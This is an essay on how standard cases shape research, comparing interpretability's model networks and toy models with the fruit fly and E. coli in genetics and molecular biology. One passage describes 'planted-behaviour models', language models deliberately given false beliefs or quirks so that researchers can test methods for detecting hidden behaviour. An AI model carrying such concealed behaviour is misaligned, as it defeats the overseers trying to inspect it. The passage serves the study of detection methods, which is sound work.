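# How standard toy results and model organisms shape interpretability research

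## Model organisms, toy models and textbook results in interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. Ordinary testing, by contrast, only records the network's outputs for given inputs. Many researchers in the field work with AI safety in mind. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, which they think may widen as systems grow.

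Interpretability researchers often study the same few networks, such as the image classifier InceptionV1 and the small language model GPT-2, and return to the same few results about them. They call these networks "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology, where it refers to heavily studied species such as the fruit fly and the mouse. Reusing the same cases lets each study build on the last. But if those cases are unusual, a field that took its questions and methods from them could become very good at explaining them and not much else. Whether this has happened has to be tested empirically.

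### Networks and their parts

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its basic units are neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights and adds up the results. In a common design, it then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The number a neuron outputs for a given input is its activation.

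Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, over many examples, in whatever direction reduces the error. Networks "aren't built; they're grown", as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) put it in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, researchers can read every weight exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, and still not know what procedure the weights carry out. Training runs that start from different random values (different "seeds") also end with different weights, and perhaps different procedures.

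The transformer is the kind of network behind modern language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each position in the text. Every layer updates that vector by addition:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons that processes each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, using several attention heads in parallel. For each position, a head scores the positions it can read from, then brings in a mixture of their information weighted by those scores. Because the layers only add to each position's vector, the final vector equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. Researchers can therefore study what each component contributed, and much of the field's method depends on this.

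A feature is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents internally. Some neurons appear to represent a single feature. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, and others that respond to dog heads. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Partly for this reason, Olah and colleagues identify features with directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest case. One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can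 also arise when a network has enough dimensions to give every feature its own.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. In InceptionV1, for example, a car detector takes input from wheel and window features. Its weights are positive for wheels at the bottom of its field of view and for windows at the top.

Researchers often use activation patching to find out which parts of a model matter in a given case. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) illustrates the method with Italy and France. The researcher asks a language model the same question about each country and saves the activations, then reruns the prompt about France with one component's activation replaced by its value from the run about Italy. If the model now gives the answer for Italy, that component carried information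 on which the answer depends. If the answer stays the same, either the component did not matter or other components compensated for it.

Researchers then commonly score the proposed circuit for faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit, run alone, reproduces the whole network's behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this tests outputs. An explanation can give the right outputs and still get the intermediate steps wrong, so they reserve the term "explanatory faithfulness" for a match between the explanation's steps and the network's.

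### Three things called "model organisms"

In the sense closest to biology, a model organism is an ordinary network that many people study. Conjecture's *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), which grew out of discussions among researchers at several AI companies and laboratories, notes that biologists work on fruit flies and mice because others have already studied them in depth, not because those species are especially fascinating. Conjecture's interpretability team thought InceptionV1 had filled that role for image networks, but that no transformer had yet done so. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has since become the usual candidate.

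A toy model is a very small network trained on an artificial task so that researchers can analyse it completely or almost completely. The best-known example is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and giving the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. A network trained on one simple task has probably learned a cleaner procedure than one trained on many tasks. Researchers choose toy models for this reason, but it is also a reason to doubt that they resemble other networks.

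The newest usage of "model organism", which goes back to 2023, refers to a language model that researchers have deliberately given a known fault or quirk. A clearer name is "planted-behaviour model". In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained models to believe eight false facts about baking cakes, among other quirks. Such models are used to test methods for finding hidden behaviour inside a network. A method that works should find the cake facts, and the researchers can check whether it has because they know what they planted.

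These objects share a name but have little else in common. Nobody knows the right answer in advance for GPT-2 small, and the risk is that too many researchers study this one network. Findings from the modular-addition network may not hold for networks that nobody has analysed as closely. A planted-behaviour model is more like a mouse bred to develop a tumour than a wild fruit fly, and it may be unrealistic because a fault that experimenters insert may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Szablewski and colleagues give good reason for this concern. They found that the success of interpretability methods depends strongly on how the quirk was trained into the model. Because the three uses carry different risks, evidence that one has misled researchers is not evidence against the other two.

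### The results everyone learns

Five findings come up so often in papers, courses and benchmarks that they count as canonical results:

- March 2020: Olah and colleagues described features and circuits in InceptionV1, including those for curves, dog heads and cars.
- 2021–22: Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found induction heads, attention heads that pick up a repeated sequence in a text and continue it as it went before.
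- September 2022: An Anthropic team showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that very small networks can pack in more features than they have dimensions.
- 2022–23: Nanda and colleagues worked out a trigonometric procedure by which a small transformer performs modular addition.
- 2022–23: Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary".

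Two of the five come from artificial tasks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another survey, goes further and describes current research as limited to toy models or small fragments of larger networks. That description needs qualifying, because by mid-2024 researchers had applied sparse autoencoders, second networks that re-express a model's activations as a few active features out of many, to models with billions of parameters. It is harder to dismiss the survey's other complaint, that findings from toy models may not apply to large networks in practical use.

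### What a good organism would look like

A field that concentrates on a few networks should choose them carefully. Sharkey and colleagues write that an ideal model organism would be open for anyone to inspect, require few resources to work with, and represent the networks people want to understand. Other researchers should be able to replicate its training, and there should be several copies trained from different random seeds.

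The requirements about training are easy to underrate. With only one trained copy of a network, a researcher cannot tell whether a property is common to such networks or an accident of a single run, and nobody can trace a mechanism to what produced it without the training data. Szablewski and colleagues worked mainly with OLMo2-1B, a language model whose whole training process and data are public, so they could blend a quirk into a late stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards.

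The requirements also conflict. Conjecture's earlier list noted that small models are more convenient but large ones have more interesting representations, and that using several seeds may be feasible only for small models. SoLU networks, a variant that appears easier to interpret, present a further difficulty. Most networks in production are not SoLU networks, so a researcher who studies one for its clarity may not be justified in generalising from the results.

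Sharkey and colleagues remark that GPT-2 and the modular-addition transformer meet only some of the criteria. The modular-addition network is easy to retrain from many seeds, but few people need to know how a network computes remainders. GPT-2 is a real language model with public weights, but OpenAI never released its training data, and it is far smaller than the models now in use. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that the choice of organism can steer the field in the wrong direction. This causal claim needs an account of how the choice of network could change what researchers do next.

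### How a standard case could steer research

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn held that scientists in settled periods work on puzzles. They learn what good puzzles and solutions look like less from rules than from exemplars, which are particular solved problems that a community admires and imitates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, exemplars suggest new puzzles, suggest ways to solve them, and serve as the standard for judging proposed solutions.

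Many of Newton's contemporaries saw a flaw in his theory of gravity because it had bodies acting on each other at a distance with no underlying mechanism. Once the theory became an exemplar, physicists dropped this objection. When Coulomb later proposed a law of electrical attraction, its resemblance to Newton's equation counted in its favour.

Kuhn had mature sciences in mind, and interpretability may not be one. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that his description of fields without a paradigm fitted theirs uncomfortably well, because researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to evaluate results. Six years later, Barez and colleagues still describe the field's scope and standards as evolving. Several local exemplars, each with its own following, are therefore more plausible than one that governs everybody. They could influence research through tools, training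 and standards of success.

Tools are the most concrete of the three. Standard machine-learning software runs networks fast but does not make their internals easy to inspect or alter. In 2022, when Conjecture complained of this, Nanda was building a library called EasyTransformer to make this easier. Once someone has written such software for one network, and others have added saved activations and worked examples, the next study of that network takes less work than the first study of another. Earlier work can also make a problem easier to study. *Toy Models of Superposition* set out possible remedies for superposition, including a search for a large set of sparsely active features, and several organisations were soon pursuing them.

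Newcomers to interpretability meet the standard cases early. In *Kuhn's Paradigms*, Kindi reads Kuhn as saying that paradigms prepare students for membership in a community, usually through textbook exercises. A spring 2023 course page at Calvin University pointed students to the indirect-object paper, Nanda's account of the modular-addition network and his list of 200 open problems. In a talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda explained the modular-addition result and told the audience that the details mattered less than the lesson that "mechanistic understanding is actually possible", at least in some contexts. This use of the result is close to what Kuhn meant by an exemplar. A reading list can show that students saw a case, but not that it shaped what they worked on later.

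Of the ways standard examples shape interpretability research, their influence on what counts as success is the most likely to go unnoticed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, argue that interpretability has no general way to choose between competing explanations, and they cite two published accounts of the same algorithmic task that both looked valid but contradicted each other. Without a general standard, researchers can end up using a famous example as one. Barez and colleagues describe a common line of circuit research in which the researcher defines a capability by a dataset of prompts, and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the network's performance on them. This test suits behaviours that fit into a tidy set of prompts with short answers better than those that unfold over a long reply, so researchers who relied on it would have a reason not to study the latter.

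A simpler explanation may make this account unnecessary. People may study GPT-2 small because it is free and runs on modest hardware, and modular addition because one person can fully understand it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, coined the phrase "streetlight interpretability" for work on models or behaviours that seem easier to interpret, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. This explanation is compatible with Kuhn's theory. He wrote in his chapter *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving* that a problem must be assured of having a solution to count as a puzzle, so researchers would be drawn towards tractable problems even if exemplars alone guided their choices.

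The two explanations predict different behavior. If researchers choose a network only for its cost and access, they should switch once another is as cheap and as open, and they should carry over little from the old case. If the standard case itself shapes their choices, they should keep using it after the practical reason has gone, or apply its task format and measure of success to the new network. Mixed cases will be common, because low cost can explain why researchers first chose a network, while the tools and training built around it explain why they still use it.

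## The fruit fly: how one species became the standard for genetics

Zoologists first kept the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* because it cost almost nothing. Geneticists kept using it partly because they had spent decades adapting it to their work. In *Lords of the Fly*, the historian Robert Kohler describes the laboratory fly as an artificial animal, a tool that its users built from a wild insect.

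### A cheap animal in an experiment on evolution

Thomas Hunt Morgan, a zoologist at Columbia University in New York, took up the fruit fly to test an idea about evolution, that intense selection would push a species into a "mutating period" of unusual variation. Laboratories had mostly used the fly for student projects, because it was plentiful in autumn and easy to replace when beginners killed it. Students usually learn that Morgan chose the fly for genetics because it suited the work. *Drosophila melanogaster: How and Why It Became a Model Organism* says he wanted something cheaper than mice that would fit into a very small laboratory. Kohler (1999), in *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics*, accepts that the fly had these advantages but denies that they explain Morgan's choice.

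The experiment ran for about two years without success. Then, in early 1910, Morgan began to find mutants, flies with a visible inherited difference. The most famous was a male with white eyes instead of red. Among its descendants, white eyes appeared in the proportions Gregor Mendel had found for inherited traits in peas, but at first only in males. Morgan had been sceptical of the theory that chromosomes, the threadlike structures in the cell nucleus, carry the factors of heredity. But white eyes were linked to sex, and so was one visible chromosome, the X, which was hard to explain unless the chromosome carried the factor for eye colour.

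Kohler attributes the timing to the size of the experiments. Visible mutations occur in perhaps a few flies per hundred thousand, and some of Morgan's crosses involved more than a hundred thousand flies. William Castle's experiments at Harvard were probably also big enough, but Castle was studying fertility and counted pupae to save time. Nobody there inspected large numbers of adults, so the experiments gave geneticists no mutants to study.

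Morgan soon dropped his other projects. With three students, Alfred Sturtevant, Calvin Bridges and Hermann Muller, he began mapping where genes lie on the chromosomes. Mapping required counting large numbers of flies, which turned up new mutants, and placing each new mutant on the map required another large count. Kohler compares the fly to a breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns. The fly geneticist Charles Metz wrote to a colleague that he would be "swamped in another month" if things kept piling up.

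### Sturtevant's map

Chromosomes come in pairs, and when an animal makes eggs or sperm, the two members of a pair can swap matching stretches, a process called crossing over. Morgan suggested that the farther apart two genes lie on a chromosome, the more often a swap will separate them. In 1911 he gave his data to Sturtevant, then an undergraduate, who went home and worked out an order for the genes that night instead of doing his homework. Sturtevant published the finished map in 1913, in *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila*. He defined one unit of distance as 1% crossing over.

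Sturtevant used six genes on the X chromosome. B affects body colour, C, O and P affect eye colour, and R and M affect the wings. C and O never separated in the crosses, so he gave them a single position, CO. To measure the distance between two genes, he bred females whose two X chromosomes carried different versions of both. A son gets his only X chromosome from his mother, so his appearance shows which combination she passed on. Sturtevant used the share of offspring with a new combination as the distance.

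| Pair of genes | Offspring with a new combination |
|---|---|
| B and CO | 1.0% |
| CO and P | 29.7% |
| B and P | 32.2% |
| P and R | 3.0% |
| CO and R | 33.7% |
| P and M | 26.9% |
| B and M | 37.6% |

The first figure alone comes from more than 21,000 flies. The map starts with B at zero and CO at 1.0. P is 29.7 from CO and farther than that from B, so it lies beyond CO, at 1.0 + 29.7 = 30.7. R is 3.0 from P and farther from CO than P is, so it lies beyond P, at 30.7 + 3.0 = 33.7. M is 26.9 from P. On the near side of P, it would be about 4 units from B, but the measured distance is 37.6, so it must lie on the far side, at 30.7 + 26.9 = 57.6.

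The numbers were not guaranteed to fit on a line. For B and P, the direct count of 32.2 is close to the 30.7 obtained by adding the shorter distances, but for B and M the direct count is 37.6 and the sum is 57.6. Sturtevant attributed this gap to double crossing over. If the chromosomes swap segments twice between two genes, the second swap restores the original combination, and the fly looks as if no swap had happened. Direct counts therefore underestimate long distances, so Sturtevant added up short ones instead.

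A later map in the group's textbook, *The Mechanism of Mendelian Heredity*, has Sturtevant's B, C, P and R in the same order: yellow body (B) at 0.0, white eyes (C) at 1.5, vermilion eyes (P) at 33.0 and miniature wings (R) at 36.1.

The standard fly was very good for locating genes. Geneticists worked out a gene's position by counting offspring, and counting more of them made the position more exact. They could place an eye-colour gene to within about one map unit without knowing what genes are made of or how this one changed the eye's colour.

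### Rebuilding the fly

Wild flies were poorly suited to such exact work. According to Kohler, they carried so many hidden lethal genes and genes that modify the effects of others that early crosses seldom gave the results Mendelian theory predicted. Results also varied with the flies' origin, food and temperature. Even the rate of crossing over, used to measure the distance between two genes, differed between stocks. The usual rate between the genes for white eyes and miniature wings was about 33%, but in *Estudios sobre el crossing over*, Detlefsen and Roberts bred from females with low rates and reduced it almost to zero in one line and to 5 or 6% in another.

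Morgan's group first standardised the food, the bottles and the procedure for crosses. Then, over about a decade, they standardised the flies themselves. Bridges did most of this work, removing troublesome genes and combining chromosomes from various stocks until the flies gave clean Mendelian results.

DNA sequencing has since provided an independent check on the early genetic map. Without one, there would be reason to distrust the map, because choosing flies because they agree with a theory looks circular. *Non-uniform chromosomal SNP density biases sites of meiotic crossovers in Drosophila melanogaster* (2026) plotted early map positions on the X chromosome against the genes' physical positions in the DNA. The points fell almost exactly on a straight line, with an r² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The study attributes this to the early flies' shared genetic background, and suggests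 that differences between stocks may have distorted later measurements. Standardising the fly thus made the map more accurate, but it also hid the variation between flies that a student of natural populations would have wanted to measure.

### Free flies and a newsletter

Morgan's group at Columbia helped other laboratories adopt the fly by sending stocks free of charge to any qualified researcher who asked, including mutants it had not yet published on. Morgan claimed no special virtue for this, since "Drosophila is like the air we breathe— there is enough for all." Kohler reconstructs the rules of the exchange from letters sent with the tubes of flies. Recipients had to return the favour if asked and tell the donor what experiments they planned. Researchers could reserve a problem for themselves for a while, but the stocks belonged to everyone.

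In 1934 Bridges and the geneticist Milislav Demerec started a newsletter, the *Drosophila Information Service*, which circulated lists of mutants and stocks, technical tips and the addresses of fly researchers. A student trained in Morgan's laboratory could take a job elsewhere and still have access to the field's tools and news.

Kohler thinks exchange, more than publication, made the fly standard and made mapping the leading form of genetics. He acknowledges that a single grant also kept Morgan's core group together for thirty years, and that for almost twenty-five years no group of similar size and talent challenged it. Some of the fly's dominance may therefore have been the dominance of one well-funded team. Rivals tried other animals. Julian Huxley hoped that the shrimp *Gammarus* would become a "British drosophila", and some of Morgan's American opponents put their hopes in flatworms,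 but neither animal caught on.

By then a competing species had to match the tools built around the fly as well as the fly itself. Kohler argues in *Lords of the Fly* that a species becomes more expensive to replace as researchers build more equipment and technique around it. Upkeep is expensive too. Nobody can yet reliably freeze fly stocks and revive them, so at the main stock centre, in Bloomington, Indiana, about 55 people move the flies in more than 70,000 stocks to fresh food every two weeks. Choosing a species for its cost is hard to separate from choosing it because it is the standard. The fly was cheap for a geneticist in 1940 largely because other geneticists had already paid for the stocks, maps and methods.

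### What the fly group set aside

The first topic that fly genetics set aside was development, the process by which an egg becomes an adult. Before 1912 Morgan's group sorted mutants by the organ they affected, such as eyes, bristles or body colour, and wrote a formula of present and absent factors for each. Every new mutant forced them to revise the formulas. They switched to mapping because they could add new mutants to a map without revising it. Kohler says that mapping separated the study of heredity from the study of development and evolution, and that many biologists at the time thought more was lost than gained.

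Morgan's group addressed the "organism-as-a-whole objection" in a section of *The Mechanism of Mendelian Heredity*, first published in 1915. They conceded that Mendel's law does not explain development, but maintained that it is a proper explanation of heredity. This is a reasonable defence of dividing the work, though it leaves open who will explain development.

The early fly geneticists were also interested in natural variation. In 1921 Sturtevant wrote that it would be "of considerable interest" to know how laboratory mutations compare with the differences between wild species (quoted in Today in Science History). Theodosius Dobzhansky, who had worked in Morgan's laboratory, later studied the genetics of wild fly populations and became a founder of evolutionary genetics. The standard animal thus helped reopen the study of evolution, once someone had found a different way to use it.

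Some things were still hard to learn from a few laboratory species. Nery, Daros and colleagues (2026), in *From few to many*, argue that the traits that suited these species to the laboratory, such as rapid reproduction and tolerance of inbreeding, also made them atypical. Sequencing a much wider range of organisms has shown how often hybrids contribute genes to new adaptations, and that they sometimes give rise to new species. It has also shown how common whole-genome doubling is, though it is rare among the standard species. But botanists knew of doubled genomes long before cheap sequencing, so reliance on the fly can hardly have hidden them from biology as a whole. Nery and colleagues also attribute the narrow sample to the money and expertise needed to develop even basic genetic resources for a new species, which few laboratories had until the mid-2000s.

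### How development came back

The gene *bithorax*, which had been on the group's maps for decades as an ordinary marker, turned out to matter a great deal for development. Mutations in it turn a fly's halteres, the small balancing organs behind its wings, into wings. In the 1940s Edward Lewis, a student of Sturtevant's, began to study how the gene affects the body plan.

The larger change came in the late 1970s, when Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus searched for every gene that sets the pattern of the fly's body. Until then, geneticists had mainly studied adult flies, because the eggs are opaque and embryos are hard to examine. Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus looked instead at the larva's outer skin, which has a regular pattern of hairs and tiny teeth in each segment. They caused mutations with a chemical, bred the flies until some embryos had two copies of the same mutation,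 and examined the skins for missing or misplaced parts. These searches produced 600 mutants in 120 genes, according to *Developmental genetics with model organisms* (Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard, 2022).

That number was surprisingly small, which made the problem manageable. The genes fell into groups with similar defects, some affecting the pattern from head to tail and others from back to belly. Later searches for genes that act through the mother found about 30 more, in only four groups. One of them, *bicoid*, codes for a protein that is most concentrated at the head end of the egg and decreases towards the tail. Other genes switch on at different concentrations of this protein, so the genes active in a cell nucleus depend roughly on its position in the egg.

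These searches depended on the earlier work, because a mutation that kills embryos will disappear from a stock unless something preserves it. Fly geneticists already had "balancer" chromosomes, which suppress crossing over and carry visible markers, so a stock can keep a lethal mutation in single copy indefinitely. Someone starting with a new insect would have had to develop these tools first.

Research on *bithorax* and related genes such as *Antennapedia*, whose mutants grow legs in place of antennae, made the fly important to people with no interest in flies themselves. In the early 1980s several laboratories isolated the DNA of these genes and found that they share a short sequence, the homeobox. It codes for the part of a protein that attaches to DNA and so helps to control other genes. Vertebrates have it too, which was the first sign that very different animals use common machinery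 to build their bodies. Later work showed that most of the main systems by which cells signal to each other in the fly embryo, including Notch, Hedgehog and Wnt, also play key roles in vertebrates. These shared genes are evidence of the fly's value that does not rely on the opinion of Nüsslein-Volhard, who is not a neutral judge.

Other findings about the fly did not generalize. Its early embryo is a single large cell with many nuclei, in which proteins can spread without crossing membranes, and vertebrates form their segments differently. Even the gene *bicoid* may be specific to flies, and biologists began comparing flies with the red flour beetle to learn which parts of the scheme other insects share. Whether a mechanism exists in other species is a separate question from whether the standard species was a good place to find it.

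The evidence that the fly narrowed biology is mixed. Development was not central to fly genetics for about sixty years, though embryologists kept studying it in frogs, chicks and sea urchins. Part of the delay was technical, because nobody could isolate and compare genes before the 1970s. But the search for developmental mutants could have begun in the 1960s, when the mutagen, the microscope and the balancer chromosomes were all available. The habit of looking at adult flies probably delayed it by some years. When somebody finally tried the search, the tools already developed for the fly made it practical.

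### Did the fly bias estimates of radiation harm?

Goldstein and Stawkowski (2026) argue in *Of Epistemes and Insects* that a "*Drosophila* bias" led scientists to a wrong conclusion about radiation and inherited damage. Many of the first experts on the subject had trained on flies. They say fly research encouraged the idea that a population exposed to radiation recovers as natural selection removes the harmful mutations, and that official bodies then adopted this idea and dismissed evidence against it from other species.

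One side of the comparison is the fly geneticists of the 1940s and 1950s, above all Muller, who had discovered that X-rays cause mutations, and Dobzhansky. In Brazil, Dobzhansky's team released irradiated flies on small islands and followed the mutations over several generations. He expected lethal genes newly created by radiation to do more harm to flies with a single copy than lethal genes already present in the wild, but his Brazilian colleagues' laboratory data showed no difference.

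The evidence on the other side comes from butterflies. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Joji Otaki and colleagues collected pale grass blue butterflies near the plant and bred them. Goldstein and Stawkowski report abnormalities such as malformed wings and broken antennae at rates of roughly 12, 18 and 34% over three generations, which suggests that the damage accumulates. UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee on the effects of radiation, replied that nobody had firmly established the link with exposure and that other factors, including the tsunami, might be responsible. It also found the results hard to reconcile with the conventional understanding of radiation.

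This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the species, because the studies measured different things. The Brazilian researchers measured how lethal genes affected survival in *Drosophila willistoni*, a relative of the standard fly. Otaki's team measured deformities in butterflies, some from a disaster area and others irradiated in the laboratory. A fair test would give flies and butterflies the same dose and look for the same damage. UNSCEAR's doubt about the cause of the deformities also doesn't depend on fly research. Its appeal to conventional understanding is more open to criticism, but that understanding does not come from flies alone. In the early 1950s William Russell, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, found that X-rays caused more than ten times as many mutations per gene in mice as in flies. The fly figure was therefore too low for a mammal, and later estimates of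 human risk relied heavily on mice.

Fly research did not reassure everyone, either. Muller warned about radiation for the rest of his life because of his fly experiments. The geneticist James Crow wrote in 1987 that Muller had been too effective, and that safety standards had become stricter than even Muller had dared to advocate. Goldstein and Stawkowski doubt that Muller's view fully prevailed, and they treat Crow's talk of "irrational" public fear as a sign of the fly's lasting influence. But if both Muller's alarm and Crow's impatience with it count as products of fly research, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the bias. Goldstein and Stawkowski are careful in places, calling the bias "possible" and reporting Otaki's warning that the butterfly results do not apply directly to other species, including humans.

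A narrower claim is better supported, that Muller's stocks and training influenced what he looked for, though they did not lead him to think radiation safe. *Technology in scientific practice*, a 2023 history of Muller's X-ray experiments, argues that Morgan's group habitually treated each mutant fly as representing a changed gene. Muller brought this habit to his X-ray work and limited the genetic effects he studied to changes in individual genes, while scientists who worked with other organisms approached the question differently.

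## E. coli and C. elegans: what carried over to other life and what did not

Fly geneticists could map a gene without knowing its chemistry or how it worked. Biologists learned much of that from *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the gut of mammals. Blount (2015), in *The unexhausted potential of E. coli*, attributes the rise of *E. coli* to convenience. Almost everyone carries hardy, harmless strains that grow quickly on many foods, so microbiology departments kept it for teaching. By the 1940s it was the standard bacterium, which made it the obvious choice for the molecular biologists of the 1950s.

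### The lac operon

Cells given a new food often start making the enzymes they need to use it. Biologists called this "enzymatic adaptation", and *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* traces the puzzle back to Louis Pasteur's observations of yeast. Jacques Monod, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, studied it in *E. coli*, which makes the enzyme for digesting lactose, the sugar in milk, only when lactose or a similar molecule is present. François Jacob and his colleagues, at the other end of the corridor, worked on viruses that lie dormant in the same bacterium. *The Operon as a Conundrum of Gene Dynamics and Biochemical Constraints* quotes Jacob's recollection that the two systems seemed "mechanistically miles apart", but in both, a protein was keeping genes switched off.

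Some mutant bacteria make the lactose enzyme all the time because they lack a working control gene, *lacI*. Jacob, Monod and Arthur Pardee mated bacteria so that cells with no working control gene or enzyme gene received both from a donor. Even without lactose, the recipients began making the enzyme within minutes, then stopped an hour or two later. This would make sense if the control gene produced a substance that blocked the enzyme gene but took time to build up.

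Jacob and Monod published their full model in 1961. An operon is a row of neighbouring genes that the cell copies into RNA as a unit. The *lac* operon has three. *lacZ* codes for the enzyme that splits lactose, *lacY* codes for a protein in the cell membrane that brings lactose in, and bacteria can grow on lactose without the third, *lacA*. In front of them lies the promoter, where the copying enzyme, RNA polymerase, attaches to the DNA. Overlapping the promoter is a short sequence called the operator. The switch works as follows:

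1. When there is no lactose, the repressor, the protein that *lacI* codes for, sits on the operator and stops RNA polymerase from copying the genes.
2. The block leaks, so the cell always has a few copies of the enzyme and the membrane protein. When lactose appears, a little gets in, and the enzyme turns some of it into a related sugar, allolactose.
3. Allolactose is the inducer. It attaches to the repressor and changes its shape, so that the repressor no longer holds tightly to the operator.
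4. RNA polymerase copies the three genes. The cell makes more of the membrane protein, which brings in more lactose, which yields more inducer.
5. When the lactose runs out, so does the inducer, and the repressor returns to the operator.

The fourth step is positive feedback, so the operon switches on quickly, as *Relatively slow stochastic gene-state switching in the presence of positive feedback* explains. The operon stays mostly inactive while the cell has glucose, an easier source of energy, because a second protein that helps RNA polymerase start transcription works only when glucose is scarce.

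### Is it true of the elephant?

Monod's best-known remark, as Lee and Vaughen (2026) quote it for students in *Keeping neurons in shape with fats*, is "What is true for *E. coli* is true for the elephant". It holds better for some findings than for others.

The genetic code carried over almost completely from *E. coli* to other life. Cells read RNA three bases at a time, and each triplet stands for an amino acid, one of the building blocks of proteins, or for "stop". Biologists worked this out largely in *E. coli* during the 1960s, and elephants use the same code. Drug companies rely on the shared code to make human insulin by putting the human gene into *E. coli*. There are a few exceptions. For example, the triplet UGA means "stop" in *E. coli* and in the elephant's main genome, but in the elephant's mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy from food, it stands for the amino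 acid tryptophan.

The principle of DNA replication carried over more than the details did. In both *E. coli* and *C. elegans*, the two strands of the double helix separate and each serves as a template for a new one. But the main copying enzymes in bacteria and animals are not closely related, and *E. coli* starts copying its chromosome at one place, while a human cell starts copying its DNA at tens of thousands of places.

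Gene regulation carried over least well. Jacob and Monod were right that some genes code for proteins that bind to DNA and control other genes, and animals have many such proteins. The rest of the *lac* scheme is a poor guide to gene regulation in animals and plants, for at least three reasons.

One difference from *E. coli* is that animal and plant cells wind their DNA around proteins called histones, forming chromatin. RNA polymerase cannot easily reach a tightly wound gene. In *E. coli*, a gene with a good promoter is usually on unless something blocks it, whereas in an animal it is usually off until other proteins open the chromatin. Nery and colleagues note that mapping chromatin has revealed kinds of regulation that the DNA sequence alone does not show.

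Most animal genes contain introns, long stretches that the cell copies into RNA and then cuts out. By cutting in different places, the cell can make several proteins from one gene. Bacterial genes for proteins almost never have introns, so studying the *lac* operon in *E. coli* would not have revealed them. Two research groups discovered them in 1977 in a virus that infects human cells.

The *lac* operator touches the promoter, but animals control many genes through enhancers, DNA sequences that can lie very far from the gene. The human enhancer that switches on *Sonic hedgehog* in developing limbs is about a million base pairs from the gene, more than a fifth of the length of a standard *E. coli* chromosome.

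*E. coli* did not keep biologists from thinking about control in complex organisms. As early as 1951, the maize geneticist Barbara McClintock proposed that "controlling systems" could explain how cells with the same hereditary material develop into different types, a question that hardly arises in a single-celled bacterium. According to *Controlling systems and controlling legacies*, she was so interested in Jacob and Monod's work that she translated one of their papers from French. Her controlling elements turned out to be pieces of DNA that move around the genome, not the general mechanism of development she had hoped for.

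### The changes in strain K-12

Monod's saying also refers to *E. coli* as if all its strains were alike. Blount reports that three strains (the laboratory strain K-12, the food contaminant O157:H7 and one that infects the urinary tract) share only 39.2% of their genes. When more strains were compared, the genes common to all of them made up less than a fifth of a total of over 16,000.

The E. coli strain K-12 came from the stool of a patient recovering from diphtheria in 1922. Stanford University kept it for teaching, and it spread from there to laboratories worldwide. For decades nobody could freeze it, so people kept it alive on agar, where it went on evolving. Biologists still call some versions "wild type", although *'Wild Type'* suggests that K-12 may now have little in common with its wild relatives or with the bacterium isolated in 1922.

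Browning, Hobman and Busby (2023), in *Laboratory strains of Escherichia coli K-12*, sequenced two early versions, WG1 and EMG2, thought to be ancestors of many of today's strains, and found that both had already changed. EMG2 and the two most widely used strains, MG1655 and W3110, have an altered form of the protein that helps RNA polymerase recognise promoters. Earlier work had shown that changes at this position affect how actively the cell transcribes several genes, including the *lac* genes. The three strains also share a mutation that makes protein synthesis stop less reliably at the stop codon UGA, and another that leaves them short of some building blocks of DNA and RNA.

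The best-studied loss is the O antigen, a chain of sugars on the cell surface that helps wild strains colonise the gut. WG1 and EMG2 both lack it because of different mutations, so something at Stanford probably favoured bacteria without it. In *O antigen biogenesis sensitises Escherichia coli K-12 to bile salts*, Qin, Hong and colleagues (2023) repaired the broken gene in MG1655. This restored the O antigen but made the bacteria far more vulnerable to the antibiotic vancomycin when the growth medium also contained bile salts. Of 51 mutants that survived this combination, 11 had fully regained their resistance, and 10 of those made less O antigen or no detectable amount. When the team grew repaired bacteria with bile salts over many generations, mutants without O antigen took over. Bacteriologists of the 1920s often used a medium containing bile salts, so bile salts are a plausible explanation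 for the loss, but no record shows that Stanford used this medium for K-12.

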